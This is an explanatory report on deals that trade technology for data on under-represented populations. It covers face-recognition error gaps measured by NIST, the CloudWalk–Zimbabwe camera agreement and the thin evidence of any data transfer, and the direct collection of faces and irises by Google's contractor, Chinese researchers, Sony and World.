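# Trading technology and infrastructure for data on under-represented populations

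## Why training data misses some populations, and how a deal can supply it

An artificial intelligence system usually works best on the kinds of people, images and sentences that are common in its training data. It tends to make more mistakes about groups that are scarce in that data. The term "demographic gap" covers both the scarcity and the higher error rate that can result.

Several companies and governments have tried to fill such gaps through what can be called data-for-technology deals, in which one side supplies technology, infrastructure, aid or money and gains access to data on a population that existing datasets cover thinly. In a well-known example, the Chinese company CloudWalk reportedly agreed to provide Zimbabwe with cameras in return for a national face database. Other deals involve patient records, languages with little text online, and African genomes, which are rare in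 the databases that geneticists use. Public information about these deals comes from a mix of contracts, announcements and accusations. The effect of scarce data on error is clearer because researchers have measured it, in most detail for faces.

### How scarcity turns into false matches

Developers train on the data they can get, which for face recognition has largely meant web photographs labelled with who is in them. People who seldom appear in labelled photographs online are therefore rare in the training set, even if nobody meant to leave them out.

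A face recogniser holds no built-in list of people. A neural network turns each photograph into a string of numbers, called a feature vector, and a second step compares two vectors and returns a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, T, and the system declares a match when the score reaches it. Two errors are possible. In a false match, photographs of two different people score T or more. In a false non-match, two photographs of the same person score less than T. Testers express each error as a rate:

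FMR(T) = different-person pairs scoring T or more ÷ all different-person pairs compared

FNMR(T) = same-person pairs scoring below T ÷ all same-person pairs compared

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate (FMR) and raises the false non-match rate (FNMR).

During training, the developer adjusts the network so that vectors from the same person move together and vectors from different people move apart. The network gets good at detecting whatever differences separate the people in the training set. If the set holds very few elderly Nigerian women, training has rarely penalised the network for confusing one of them with another, so the network has had little pressure to learn the features that distinguish them. Their vectors end up close together, and two strangers from that group score as more alike than two strangers from a well-covered group usually do.

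A modest shift in scores can do a lot of damage, because operators put the threshold far out in the tail. If strangers' scores followed a bell curve, a threshold four standard deviations above the average would let through about 3 pairs in 100,000. Move the whole curve up by one standard deviation for some group, leave the threshold alone, and about 135 pairs in 100,000 get through, some 40 times as many. And the threshold does stay put. As NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* points out, a system usually has no means of resetting itself according to who is in the photograph. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency.)

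False non-matches have a somewhat different cause. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency's current set of results tables, ties them strongly to poor image quality, as when bad lighting underexposes dark skin or nobody has adjusted the camera for a very tall person. Better cameras may reduce these errors more than extra training faces would.

### What NIST found

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), published by NIST as NISTIR 8280, tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: police mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers at the border. Only the mugshots had race recorded. For the other images, the study used country of birth as a stand-in for race, and kept to 24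 countries with little long-distance immigration.

False match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. On the good-quality application photographs, West African, East African and East Asian faces produced the most false matches and East European faces the fewest. On the US mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates, and African Americans and Asians also had raised rates.

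A number of algorithms from Chinese developers were an exception, with low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on Caucasian ones. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) cites earlier work with a similar pattern, in which a "Western" algorithm did better on Caucasian faces and an "East Asian" algorithm did better on East Asian ones. This suggests that developers train on the faces most readily available to them.

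That is only an interpretation, though, because Grother and colleagues trained no models, did not try to explain the differences, and used a developer's location as a proxy for what was in its data. Scarcity also fits some of their results badly. In most algorithms and datasets, women's false match rates were 2 to 5 times men's, and *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) shows the same upward shift in women's scores across Caucasian, African American and Asian groups. Women are not a rare population, so either they are also scarce in training sets or something besides scarcity contributes to the difference.

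By December 2025 NIST was blunter about why false match rates differ between groups. It said that developers do not train algorithms on diverse data and do not train them to equalise those rates. The second cause matters a lot for data-for-technology deals, because a company could acquire millions of African faces and still ship a recogniser with a wide gap if nobody had made equal error rates a goal. Developers can also narrow the gap without new faces. Some, including Idemia and NEC, gave NIST search algorithms in which Grother and colleagues could detect no difference in false positives between groups. A search algorithm can use the database it searches to correct its scores, whereas an algorithm that only compares two photographs has no database to use.

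A buyer can look up individual products in NIST's current tables. For each algorithm, NIST sets a threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 0.00003, then lists the best and worst rates among 50 groups (five regions, five age bands, two sexes) and the ratio between them. Separate columns compare East African, East Asian and South Asian faces with East European ones. In 2022, NIST published a draft of its follow-up report, NISTIR 8429, which compares ways of summarising these gaps. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported at the time that the worst group's false match rate ranged from about 6 to over 300 times the geometric mean of all groups, depending on the algorithm.

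The worst-served group also varies. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), one system's false match rate was 2.5 times the median on Indian faces, 1.0 times on Black faces and 0.3 times on White faces. For seven open systems in the paper, the highest group's rate on ordinary photographs was only 2.8 to 3.6 times the lowest group's. These smaller ratios do not by themselves show that the problem has shrunk, because the paper uses broad ethnic categories, while NIST splits people by region, age and sex at once, which produces more extreme results.

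### A search of 10,000 faces

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* fairly objects to all these ratios because the absolute differences between groups are often below 1%. Whether that is small depends on how many comparisons a system makes.

Take one algorithm at one threshold, with NIST's own figures. The false match rate is about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Now search a single photograph against a database of 10,000 other people from the same group, none of whom is the person in the photograph. The expected number of false matches is the size of the database times the false match rate:

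Polish men: 10,000 × 1/16,000 ≈ 0.6

Nigerian women: 10,000 × 1/72 ≈ 139

The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where N is the size of the database. This is about 46% for the Polish man and nearly 100% for the Nigerian woman.

*NIST Face Recognition Benchmarks* (2026), a guide by the face verification vendor Verihubs, gives more extreme false match rates of 1 in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50 and roughly 1 in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over, which it attributes to NISTIR 8429. Those rates would give 0.4 and about 286 false matches per 10,000 comparisons of different people. The figures are secondhand, but a gap of that size is plausible. *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (Grother, 2022), a presentation of the same report, showed another algorithm with rates of 1 in 30,000 for Polish men and about 1 in 30 for Chinese women over 65.

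The 220-fold gap does not measure the effect of nationality or race alone, because the two groups differ in sex and age as well as country. The formula also assumes 10,000 independent comparisons, and NIST warns that it fails for search algorithms that adjust scores against the whole database or skip most comparisons. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) likewise found that group differences in searches need not match those in one-to-one comparisons.

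False matches also depend on who is in the database. They are generally at least ten times rarer between people of different groups than within a group, so an elderly Nigerian woman would rarely be falsely matched against a database of Poles. They are most common when the people in the database and the people passing the cameras both come from a group whose faces the algorithm distinguishes poorly. A national system in Nigeria would be in that position if its recogniser were trained mostly on faces from other populations. Its operator could raise the threshold until the worst-served group had a tolerable false match rate, as NIST advises, but this would cause more false non-matches. Alternatively, the supplier could retrain the recogniser on local faces, which gives it a reason to want them.

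### Which data trains which model

Individual-level data has one record per person, such as a face image or a patient file, with or without the name. Developers use it to train face recognisers and diagnostic models. A face recogniser needs to know which photographs show the same person, but not that person's name, so a database with numbers in place of names trains it just as well. Several photographs of each person are more useful than one, because the network also has to learn which changes in a face to ignore. A register with a single portrait per citizen is therefore less useful for training than its size suggests.

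The same goes for medicine. A model that reads chest X-rays learns from individual patients' scans paired with their diagnoses. A model that predicts who will stop treatment needs the histories of patients who stopped and patients who did not.

Aggregated data consists of totals and rates for groups, such as the number of HIV patients on treatment in each district. It can help to forecast demand for drugs or show where clinics are short of staff. It cannot be used to teach a model to read scans, because it contains none, or to link one patient's symptoms to that patient's outcome. Much of the argument over health data depends on whether the data is aggregated or consists of individual patient records. The term "health data" in a press release could mean either, because one national system may hold both district totals and patient files.

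Usage data, a less obvious kind, records what people type into a free service and how they respond to the answers. It is individual-level data if the provider logs it by account. For a language with little text online, it may be one of the few large sources of everyday writing.

### What the two sides exchange, and who agrees

The deals take a few recurring forms. A company may supply cameras, servers or software to a government in return for access to a database that the equipment helps to build. A donor state may make aid conditional on access to an existing information system. A developer may offer a service free, or at a discount, and keep the usage data. A company may also pay individuals directly for a scan or a recording. People paid this way know what they did and how much they received for it, whereas users of a free service may not realise that they are giving data in exchange.

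Consent can also come from individuals, communities or states. Individual consent, given by the person whose data it is, suits data that has not yet been collected. It is awkward for existing records, since a ministry would have to go back to millions of people. With community consent, a council or similar body agrees on behalf of a group's members, though there may be disputes about who can speak for the group. With state consent, a government agrees on behalf of its citizens, and one signature can cover an entire population, including people who never hear of the agreement.

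NIST's own study is an ordinary example of the last arrangement. The 8.49 million people in it had applied for visas or immigration benefits, crossed a border, or had a mugshot taken, and NIST, a government agency, then reused their photographs. The 99 developers sent their software to NIST, which ran it and gave them error rates for their algorithms but not the photographs.

### Five questions for any deal

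Less equipment may arrive than was announced, and it may be lent or sold at a discount rather than given.

Readers who want to know what data moved can look for the data sharing agreement, the contract or annex that sets out who may see which data, for what purpose and for how long. The agreement shows only what was permitted, so evidence of an actual transfer has to come from elsewhere, such as an audit, a court file or an official's testimony.

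It matters who agreed to a deal, and at which of the three levels, because a minister's signature and a patient's signature address different objections, and a deal can have one without the other.

Convincing evidence that a model improved would be the error rate for the group in question before and after training on the new data, at a comparable threshold. For faces, NIST's tables partly provide this because they date each algorithm a company submits. But a later algorithm might have a smaller gap between groups because its method changed. Coverage is also patchy. One NIST chart compares men from 22 countries of birth, but the only African countries are Ghana, Liberia, Nigeria and Kenya, so it would not directly show a gain for faces from southern Africa.

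After a deal, the side that supplied the data may keep working equipment, trained staff, a copy of the data or a share of later profits. Terms that return part of the gains to the people who supplied the data are called benefit sharing. Data sovereignty is the power of a state or community to decide how others store, use and move data about its people, which it can strengthen or surrender in a deal. A deal may also leave a country dependent, unable to run, replace or bargain over a system without its foreign supplier. Lock-in, the cost of changing supplier, grows as data, staff and procedures become fitted to one system, so a contract that was easy to leave in its first year may be very expensive to leave in its fifth.

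## Zimbabwe and CloudWalk: cameras in return for a national face database

CloudWalk Technology, a face-recognition company in the southern Chinese city of Guangzhou, signed a framework agreement with the government of Zimbabwe on 26 March 2018. Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, reported two days later that senior Zimbabwean officials had attended the ceremony at the company's headquarters. CloudWalk was then about three years old and had a turnover of 800 million yuan (about $128 million) in 2017.

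The project was part of the Belt and Road Initiative, through which China finances and builds infrastructure abroad. Marbridge Daily's *CloudWalk to Provide AI Tech and Equipment for Zimbabwe's Finance, Security Industries* (2018) summarised CloudWalk's notice, in which it presented the deal as the Chinese AI industry's first project in Africa and a test for exporting AI technology. Yao Zhiqiang, strategic director of CloudWalk's research and development centre in Chongqing, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the company was "lucky" to get the order, which came on the recommendation of the Guangzhou government. In the extract that Identity Week carried, Yao added that the Zimbabweans wanted a package covering infrastructure, technology and biology, not just face recognition.

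A framework agreement usually names areas of cooperation and leaves prices, quantities and deadlines to later contracts. But later writers describe the transfer of Zimbabweans' facial data to China as if the two sides had agreed on the details.

### What CloudWalk was to build

The early reports largely agree on the equipment. Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project* reported in April 2018 that CloudWalk would set up a smart financial services network, put face recognition into airports, railway stations and bus stations, and help Zimbabwe build a national face database. The company called the system "Eagle Eye". According to RADII's *China Exports Facial Scan Tech to Zimbabwe*, it consisted of a biometrics platform with a recognition engine, data analysis software, infrared binocular cameras and face-scanning stations.

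The cameras are of limited use without the database, because the system can identify only people who are already on file. CloudWalk could also use the database as training data if it had a copy or permission to train on the files inside Zimbabwe. Helping to build the database therefore does not necessarily mean that the company takes it to China.

Yao said the company wanted the data because technology for Asian faces and technology for black faces differ considerably, in facial bones and features as well as colour, and a system needs enough data to learn the differences. Quartz's *China is exporting facial recognition software to Africa, expanding its vast database* reported these remarks in 2018, and also reported that CloudWalk was developing a system to recognise different hairstyles and body shapes.

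CloudWalk also had a hardware solution, a structured-light system that projects a pattern onto a face and works out the face's shape from how the pattern bends. The system therefore depends less on skin colour than an ordinary photograph does. It works at short range, for example at a payment terminal. A camera watching a crowded station captures mostly flat images, and photographs of Zimbabweans would have helped most there.

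### The case for the deal

Supporters talked mostly about crime and convenience. In the Global Times text that Best Practice AI reproduces, Shen Xiaolei, a researcher at the Institute of West Asian and African Studies in Beijing, pointed to robberies and shootings in Zimbabwe. Shingi Magada, a Zimbabwean business consultant, described watching "with envy" as people in China paid for meals with their faces. Yao said the government hoped to modernise the country faster by working with leading Chinese firms.

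Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China's AI aspirations) threw a wrench* quotes a similar promise about groceries and electricity bills from Chris Mutsvangwa, a special adviser to President Emmerson Mnangagwa. Louis Idehen, who runs a Nigerian technology company, thought African countries would welcome anything that made lives and property safer, but warned that Zimbabweans might find the system invasive if they saw no significant benefit.

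If Zimbabwe was going to install face recognition anyway, training it on local faces could also make it less likely to confuse Zimbabweans with one another, which could reduce wrongful stops and failed payments. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Beijing presented the exchange as "win-win", with better datasets for Chinese companies and advanced technology for Zimbabwe.

The accuracy argument holds only if Zimbabweans benefit when the state identifies them correctly, and an opposition activist at a protest may well prefer that it fail to. Travers, in *Algorithmic Coloniality?* (2024), interviewed or surveyed ten Zimbabwean professionals, including human rights workers, engineers and a machine learning specialist, and concluded that the ruling party, ZANU-PF, wanted the cameras mainly to hold on to power. Travers notes that the cameras went into the centres of Harare and Bulawayo,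 where crime was not statistically higher than elsewhere, and cites a 2020 review of court records that found no public conviction based on them.

The lack of convictions is weaker evidence than it sounds, since police can use a camera for leads without mentioning it in court. But the government has offered little evidence to the contrary. Nick Mangwana, a government spokesman, told The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly hostile to the Chinese government, that Zimbabwe had "one of Africa's most sophisticated crime-fighting tools", but he declined to discuss how the security forces use it (Taylor, 2025, *The Rise Of China's 'Surveillance Colonialism' In Africa*). CloudWalk declined to comment.

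### Did the faces reach China?

In May 2018, CloudWalk said it was training its system on data it had collected itself while it waited for a database from the Zimbabwean government, according to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*, which reported on Yao's interview. The next stage depended on cameras and networks that Zimbabwe had yet to build, and the coming election had also affected the project. Many accounts nevertheless state as fact that Zimbabwe sent CloudWalk millions of faces.

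The figure of "millions" seems to go back to Quartz, which wrote that Zimbabwe *will share* a database of millions of faces. Soon afterwards, Dzoma's *Zimbabwe Government Is Sending Our Faces To China*, on the Zimbabwean site Techzim, put the claim in the present tense. By September 2020 The Atlantic was describing the transfer as a contractual duty, in a passage that Mind Matters (2020) quotes.

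The US government made the same claim in December 2021. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*, the agreement required Zimbabwe to send images from the surveillance network to CloudWalk's offices in China so that the company could improve its recognition of people with different skin pigmentation. The Treasury cited no document, but it may hold unpublished evidence, so the statement deserves some weight. However, it describes only an obligation, without any indication that Zimbabwe fulfilled it.

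The Treasury also described different data from Quartz, which wrote about a database, whereas the Treasury wrote about camera images. Unsorted camera images and single portraits of each person are both weak training data, but together they would be far more useful to CloudWalk than either alone.

In June 2022, Biometric Update published *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean's face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking*. Despite the headline, the article said only that the company was "getting nearer" to a database of all registered voters. It also quoted Global Voices, an international network of writers and activists, as expecting the partnership to reach camera and network development soon. Yao had said much the same four years earlier, so the quote may repeat an old statement.

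Travers makes the fullest case that a transfer happened, writing that the government turned over huge amounts of biometric data. Travers cites press reports, a 2019 letter to a UN rapporteur from the Zimbabwean branch of the Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA), and two informants. One informant said evidence was "now" emerging that CloudWalk trained on the data, and the other said handing over data was part of the deal. In the words Travers quotes, neither describes having seen the data or the contract. Travers also reads Yao's interview as showing that CloudWalk was already using Zimbabwean data, which conflicts with the May 2018 report that the company was still waiting for it.

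The exchange also seems to have run into trouble. Travers cites Musodza and colleagues (2022), who say the deal stalled after Zimbabwe asked for a discount. *Digital ID in Zimbabwe*, Baker's study for the non-profit The Engine Room, reports that the government came to see what its citizens' data was worth to China and demanded a better deal, and that Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, then made an offer. Baker's source is Prasso's 2019 Bloomberg article, *China's Digital Silk Road Is Looking More Like an Iron Curtain*. A consultant in the negotiations said, "We were just giving away our data," which could mean that data had already left the country or that the proposed terms were too generous. Zimbabwe's government also turned down a US health agreement in 2026.

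*Capturing the Face*, an essay published in early 2026 by Zheng, a doctoral candidate in anthropology at Duke University, traces the data-transfer claim to its origin. The key source is the Global Times interview, which the newspaper has since deleted and which survives only in the Internet Archive. Yet Zheng also writes that the agreement led to mass collection of Zimbabweans' data, citing the interview and a 2018 Chinese report whose title indicates that the project was at the database-building stage.

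None of these accounts quotes the agreement, names an official who sent the files or gives a date for a shipment. It is well established that the two sides signed a deal and that CloudWalk wanted and expected to get images of Zimbabwean faces. It remains unproven whether the company received any, how many it received, or whether it trained on them.

### The voter roll and consent

Critics often connect CloudWalk to the voter roll because Zimbabwe was collecting facial images on a large scale around the time of the deal. Before the July 2018 election, the government introduced biometric voter registration. According to Global Voices, citizens had to supply photographs, fingerprints, identity numbers and home addresses, and officials told them they might otherwise be unable to vote. On polling day, election staff asked only for ordinary identity cards and did not check photographs or fingerprints.

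CloudWalk did not run this system. Baker reports that Laxton Group, another China-based company, won the contract for the registration kits, and that the Zimbabwe Electoral Commission chose Ipsidy, a US company, to remove duplicate entries. The 2018 reports of CloudWalk's agreement mention finance, security and transport but not elections. The later description of the deal as infrastructure in return for voters' faces is therefore accurate only if the commission or some other agency passed its files on to CloudWalk, which nobody has documented.

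Zimbabweans had reasons to doubt that the state would keep the files to itself. After the vote, ruling-party agents went door to door recording the serial numbers on registration slips. Voters had received text messages, apparently from the ruling party, that correctly named the candidates in their areas, and hackers had broken into the commission's database. These episodes are evidence that the files were poorly protected within Zimbabwe, but not that they were sent to Guangzhou.

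The law offered little protection when MISA Zimbabwe's *Digest* (2018) reviewed it in May 2018. Section 29(b) of the Access to Information and Protection of Privacy Act let public bodies collect personal information for national security, public order and law enforcement. MISA Zimbabwe doubted that this power covered giving facial data to a private Chinese company. Section 57 of the Constitution guaranteed privacy, but no statute regulated the transfer of personal data abroad.

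MISA Zimbabwe also invoked the data protection principle that an organisation should use data only for the purpose for which it was collected. CloudWalk would violate this principle if it trained a face recognition system on photographs that people gave in order to vote, drive or get a passport. But the principle had no clear statutory force in Zimbabwe, so a citizen who objected had little to rely on beyond the general right to privacy.

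The state's own consent was also weak. MISA Zimbabwe cited Parliament's duty under section 327(3) of the Constitution to approve international agreements made under the president's authority, and urged members to consider the privacy implications of this one. According to Travers, the government concluded the deals with CloudWalk and Hikvision without parliamentary approval or public consultation.

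Baker's researchers held interviews and six focus groups in March and April 2019. Most of the people they spoke to feared that officials might use or share their data without asking, and some thought that enrolling for a biometric identity card would count as agreeing to surveillance. Even a signed consent form would mean little from people like the farmworker who relied on aid and said, "We just give them our data for survival".

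*Win-Win or Win Lose?* (Hussein, 2022), a legal article, objects that exchanging Zimbabweans' face data for equipment can count as a gain for them only if the exchange respected the principles of biometric data protection, above all consent. The article assumes the exchange took place, which is more than the evidence supports, but its argument also applies to an offer that nobody carried out.

Zimbabwe later passed a data protection act that covers transfers abroad. A human rights lawyer told Travers in February 2023 that the authorities were highly unlikely to enforce the act against China.

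### What an accuracy test could prove

A recogniser that had trained on millions of Zimbabwean faces ought to confuse Zimbabweans with one another less often, so accuracy tests look like an indirect way to find out what CloudWalk received. NIST's comparison of East African with East European faces, which pairs strangers of the same sex, age band and region, is a single ratio:

R = geometric mean of the 10 East African rates ÷ geometric mean of the 10 East European rates

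The ten rates come from five age bands for each sex. A ratio of 1 means that the two regions have equal false match rates on average, but the rates for particular groups can still differ widely. For example, R would be 1 if an algorithm's East African rate were ten times the East European rate for elderly women, one tenth of it for young men, and equal to it for the other eight groups.

A steep fall in a CloudWalk algorithm's ratio after 2018 would have been good for East African travellers, but it would not have shown that Zimbabwean data was responsible. CloudWalk says it was already training on faces it had collected itself. Zheng notes that the company's home city had hosted hundreds of thousands of African migrants over two decades, but does not suggest that CloudWalk photographed them. A change of training method could also have narrowed the gap.

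The comparison also leaves out much of what CloudWalk was selling. NIST's tests have no southern African column, and they use flat photographs, so they don't evaluate structured-light hardware. A poor score would be just as inconclusive, because a company can hold data and train on it badly or not at all.

A convincing test would compare two versions of one algorithm, trained with and without the Zimbabwean images, on Zimbabweans who appear in neither training set. Only CloudWalk could arrange that, and Zheng found the company reluctant to discuss what happened to the data and how it trained the system.

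### Transsion's phones

Zheng compares CloudWalk, whose deal drew complaints about surveillance, with Transsion, another southern Chinese company, which won customers in Africa with its Tecno, Itel and Infinix phones. In April 2018, the month after CloudWalk signed its deal, Transsion released the Tecno Camon X and X Pro, with cameras and face unlocking designed for darker skin. It already had over 30% of the African smartphone market, about double Samsung's share.

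The two companies needed data for different purposes, because a face recogniser has to tell individuals apart, whereas a phone camera mostly has to reproduce a face well. In 2025, engineers at Transsion and researchers at the University of Leeds published a method that finds the areas of an image dominated by skin, then adjusts the white balance, the correction for the colour of the light. Much of that work can be done with skin-reflectance measurements from volunteers and doesn't require a national register.

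Transsion's record on consent is still unclear. The company reportedly analysed several million photographs of dark-skinned Africans, but Zheng could not establish how it collected them. One employee said that the company photographed mixed-race staff and sent the pictures to headquarters because internal collection raised no consent issues. That assumption is doubtful when the employer is the one asking. Zheng considers the Leeds collaboration more careful about consent.

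Buyers of a Tecno phone can judge the product for themselves and choose another brand next time, while Zimbabweans walking past an airport camera have no such choice. But Zheng also sees problems with the commercial route. YouTube reviewers found that Tecno's beautification feature slightly lightened skin, which Zheng attributes to Chinese beauty standards built into the default settings. Zheng argues that both Tecno and CloudWalk turn Black Africans into training data, then use the language of inclusion to draw attention away from who sets the standards and who holds the power.

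That criticism is persuasive about marketing but less so as an objection to accuracy itself. A user whose phone fails to unlock in the evening has a practical complaint, whatever the manufacturer's motives. Zheng relies on public documents, reviews and company statements, which cannot show whether either company's technology became more accurate. At least in English, CloudWalk has stopped advertising its work on African faces and now emphasises recognising people in masks.

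### Sanctions and new suppliers

The United States has penalised CloudWalk mainly over its work in China. In December 2021, the Treasury barred Americans from trading in the publicly listed securities of CloudWalk and seven other Chinese companies. It accused CloudWalk of developing software to track Tibetans and Uyghurs and to alert the authorities when too many people gathered in one place, and mentioned Zimbabwe as an example of the technology's use abroad. CloudWalk was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports of US technology to the companies on it.

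The US Defense Department added CloudWalk to its own list of Chinese military companies in October 2022. The listing carried no sanctions, according to Biometric Update's *US goes deeper with list of Chinese tech firms*. CloudWalk was still on the list in June 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). The reasons given are indirect ownership by the body that oversees China's state companies and government help through the "Little Giant" programme for specialised smaller firms. CloudWalk's entry does not mention Zimbabwe, and none of these measures stops Zimbabwe from buying the company's equipment.

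Mutsvangwa confirmed in 2018 that some CloudWalk cameras had arrived. That year he also signed a memorandum of understanding with Hikvision, which supplied cameras for border posts and, later, smart-city projects. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, built much of the network that supports the cameras. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) reports that in 2020 the government paid $20 million towards a surveillance system with Huawei, the first part of a $100 million contract due to end in 2025. Travers notes that Huawei has contested reports of the contract.

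In February 2021 Mnangagwa opened a National Data Centre in Harare. The government had completed it with Chinese support and was linking it to databases across state institutions. Huawei consultants had reportedly advised on digitising birth and identity records. With those records connected, the state could match a camera image to a name even if CloudWalk's database never existed in the form that the 2018 reports described.

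Companies from outside China are also involved. Mulk International, from the United Arab Emirates, is financing a $500 million Cyber City outside Harare with surveillance cameras around it, according to SouthWorld's *Zimbabwe. Big Brother is watching you with a little help from China*. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) describes plans there to match live images of people against central databases and alert the police.

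It is unclear how much of this works. After three female opposition activists reported that state agents had abducted and tortured them in May 2020, Mnangagwa denied it, saying the government had been able to trace where they walked and slept and whom they talked to. Travers takes this as a sign that the surveillance network helped to target the women, but also records conflicting reports about the extent to which the network operates. The president had an interest in exaggerating its reach. One of Travers's informants observed that people who believe they are being watched may give up on politics whether or not the cameras are switched on.

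## Collecting faces and irises from individuals instead of governments

CloudWalk approached a government because a government could supply millions of faces at once. Other developers have sought similar data directly from individuals, either by offering gift cards, fees or cryptocurrency or by asking for volunteers. Their results help to show whether a developer needs a government database.

### Gift cards in Atlanta

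In October 2019, the New York Daily News reported that a Google contractor had offered Black people $5 gift cards to complete a demographic survey and play "a selfie game", in which they followed a dot around a phone screen. Workers employed by the recruitment firm Randstad approached students, homeless people and visitors to the BET Awards in Atlanta. They did not make clear that the phone was capturing the players' faces, or that the images would train a face recognition algorithm (Fortune, 2019).

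The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* quotes an email in which Google executives said they wanted a feature that "works across different skin tones and face shapes". Reports disagree about whether Google or Randstad chose whom to target. Wong (2019) wrote in *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* that Google managers directed the workers towards people with darker skin and people likely to be tempted by a $5 card. One former contractor said the instruction was to pick homeless people because they were "least likely to say anything to the media". But an unnamed source told the Daily News that no Google manager was present when Randstad gave the order to focus on Black homeless people.

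Either way, the collection could have made phones work better for Black customers. The people in the street could not weigh that benefit, because the workers had presented the scan as a game.

### Volunteers in northern Nigeria

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences took more care over consent. For *CASIA-Face-Africa*, Muhammad, Wang and colleagues (2021) photographed about 1,200 volunteers in the northern Nigerian states of Kano and Katsina over three months. Each volunteer signed a form allowing their facial data to be used only for academic research. Two ordinary cameras and one near-infrared camera took pictures at the same time, by day and by night, indoors and outdoors. After discarding the poor images, the team had 38,546 pictures of 1,183 people. Most of the women wore headscarves, which are relatively scarce in photographs online.

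Muhammad and colleagues tested twelve existing models on the new images but did not train any on them, so their work did not improve the recognition of African faces. At a threshold that gave a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the best model missed 6.5% of same-person pairs when both pictures came from the ordinary cameras, and about 60% when one picture was near-infrared.

The poor scores do not prove racial bias, although the team took them as proof. Everyone in the database is African, so there is no other group for comparison, and bad lighting or the change of camera could explain many of the errors. Skipping alignment, the step that rotates and scales a face so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions, raised the best model's miss rate from 6.5% to 84.5%. Skipping it would probably cause trouble for any population, but the result means that a good recogniser could fail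 on African faces if the software that locates their features does so badly.

Three of the models they compared used the same simple training method on different collections of faces. The model trained on celebrity photographs from the film website IMDb missed 49% of same-person pairs. A second, whose training set matched the world's ethnic mix, missed 30%, and a third, trained on equal numbers from each group, missed 25%. These results are consistent with the idea that varied faces help, although the collections may also have differed in size. But the best of the twelve models was trained on a collection dominated by American and British actors, so the training method and the quantity of data seem to matter at least as much.

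The database is much better for testing than for training. Its 1,183 people form almost 700,000 pairs of different people, enough to measure a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. But developers train on far more people (one widely used web collection has 100,000). Only 17 of the Nigerian volunteers came back for a second session, so the pictures show little about how a face changes from one month to the next. A company like CloudWalk also could not build a commercial product on these faces without violating the terms the volunteers consented to.

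### Sony's paid participants

Sony AI, the Japanese company's research arm, released a dataset in November 2025 that covers many more countries but not many more people. The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) has over 10,000 images of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. Sony told participants about the project and its potential risks before they agreed, and paid them, according to Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI*. Participants can withdraw their consent and have Sony remove their images, though this cannot by itself erase copies that researchers have already downloaded.

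In the accompanying Nature paper, Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 existing datasets and judged that it set a higher standard for diversity and consent, according to Nature Asia's summary. They were assessing their own work, but the advantage is plausible because participants supplied details about themselves that researchers often have to guess from a photograph. The team also acknowledged that the dataset was difficult and expensive to make.

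FHIBE is too small to measure rare errors well in a single place. If the participants came evenly from the 81 places, each place would have about 25 people with five pictures each. That makes 300 pairs of different people and 7,500 comparisons between their pictures. At the overall false match rate of 0.00003 that NIST uses in its tables, a tester should expect about 0.2 false matches among them. A tester who found none would learn almost nothing about whether that place's rate was normal or several times higher. FHIBE is more useful for measuring common errors, such as failing to find a face in a picture, and differences between large regions.

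FHIBE is also far too small to train a face recogniser. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) state in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that Sony created it to evaluate fairness and robustness. A developer who uses it to find a gap still has to get the missing faces from another source.

### Why World wanted irises from many countries

World, formerly called Worldcoin, collected biometric data on a much larger scale. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project, and the San Francisco company Tools for Humanity developed it under its chief executive, Alex Blania. They planned to give everyone on Earth a share of a new cryptocurrency. To stop people from claiming twice, contractors would photograph each person's irises with a chrome sphere called the Orb. Software would turn the images into a code and compare it with every code already on file.

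As in searches of a face database, false matches become more common as the number of people on file grows. If the false match rate is one in a million and 450,000 people are on file, a newcomer has 0.45 false matches on average and about a 36% chance of at least one. A single false match is enough for the system to wrongly refuse them as a duplicate. With a billion people on file, the company's target for 2023, the average is 1,000. To refuse fewer than 1% of honest newcomers at that size, the system would need a false match rate of about one in 100 billion. If that rate were ten times higher for people from one country, the system would refuse nearly one in ten of them.

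A system meant for everyone has to work on everyone's eyes. According to a passage reproduced by OODAloop, the first Orbs had particular difficulty with the eyes of Asian people. The company told BuzzFeed News that it had always tried to test in a sample of countries "representative of the world as a whole". Blania added that the tests also showed how the Orb performed in the heat in Kenya and in freezing weather in Norway.

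The company did not need a government's iris records because it could scan people directly. By December 2021 it had 230,000 sign-ups with only 30 Orbs in the field, and by March 2022 it had scanned about 450,000 people in 24 countries. Four years after the CloudWalk agreement, its contractors had worked in Zimbabwe, among other places. Operators told BuzzFeed News that police there had detained at least two of them.

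### How World recruited its test users

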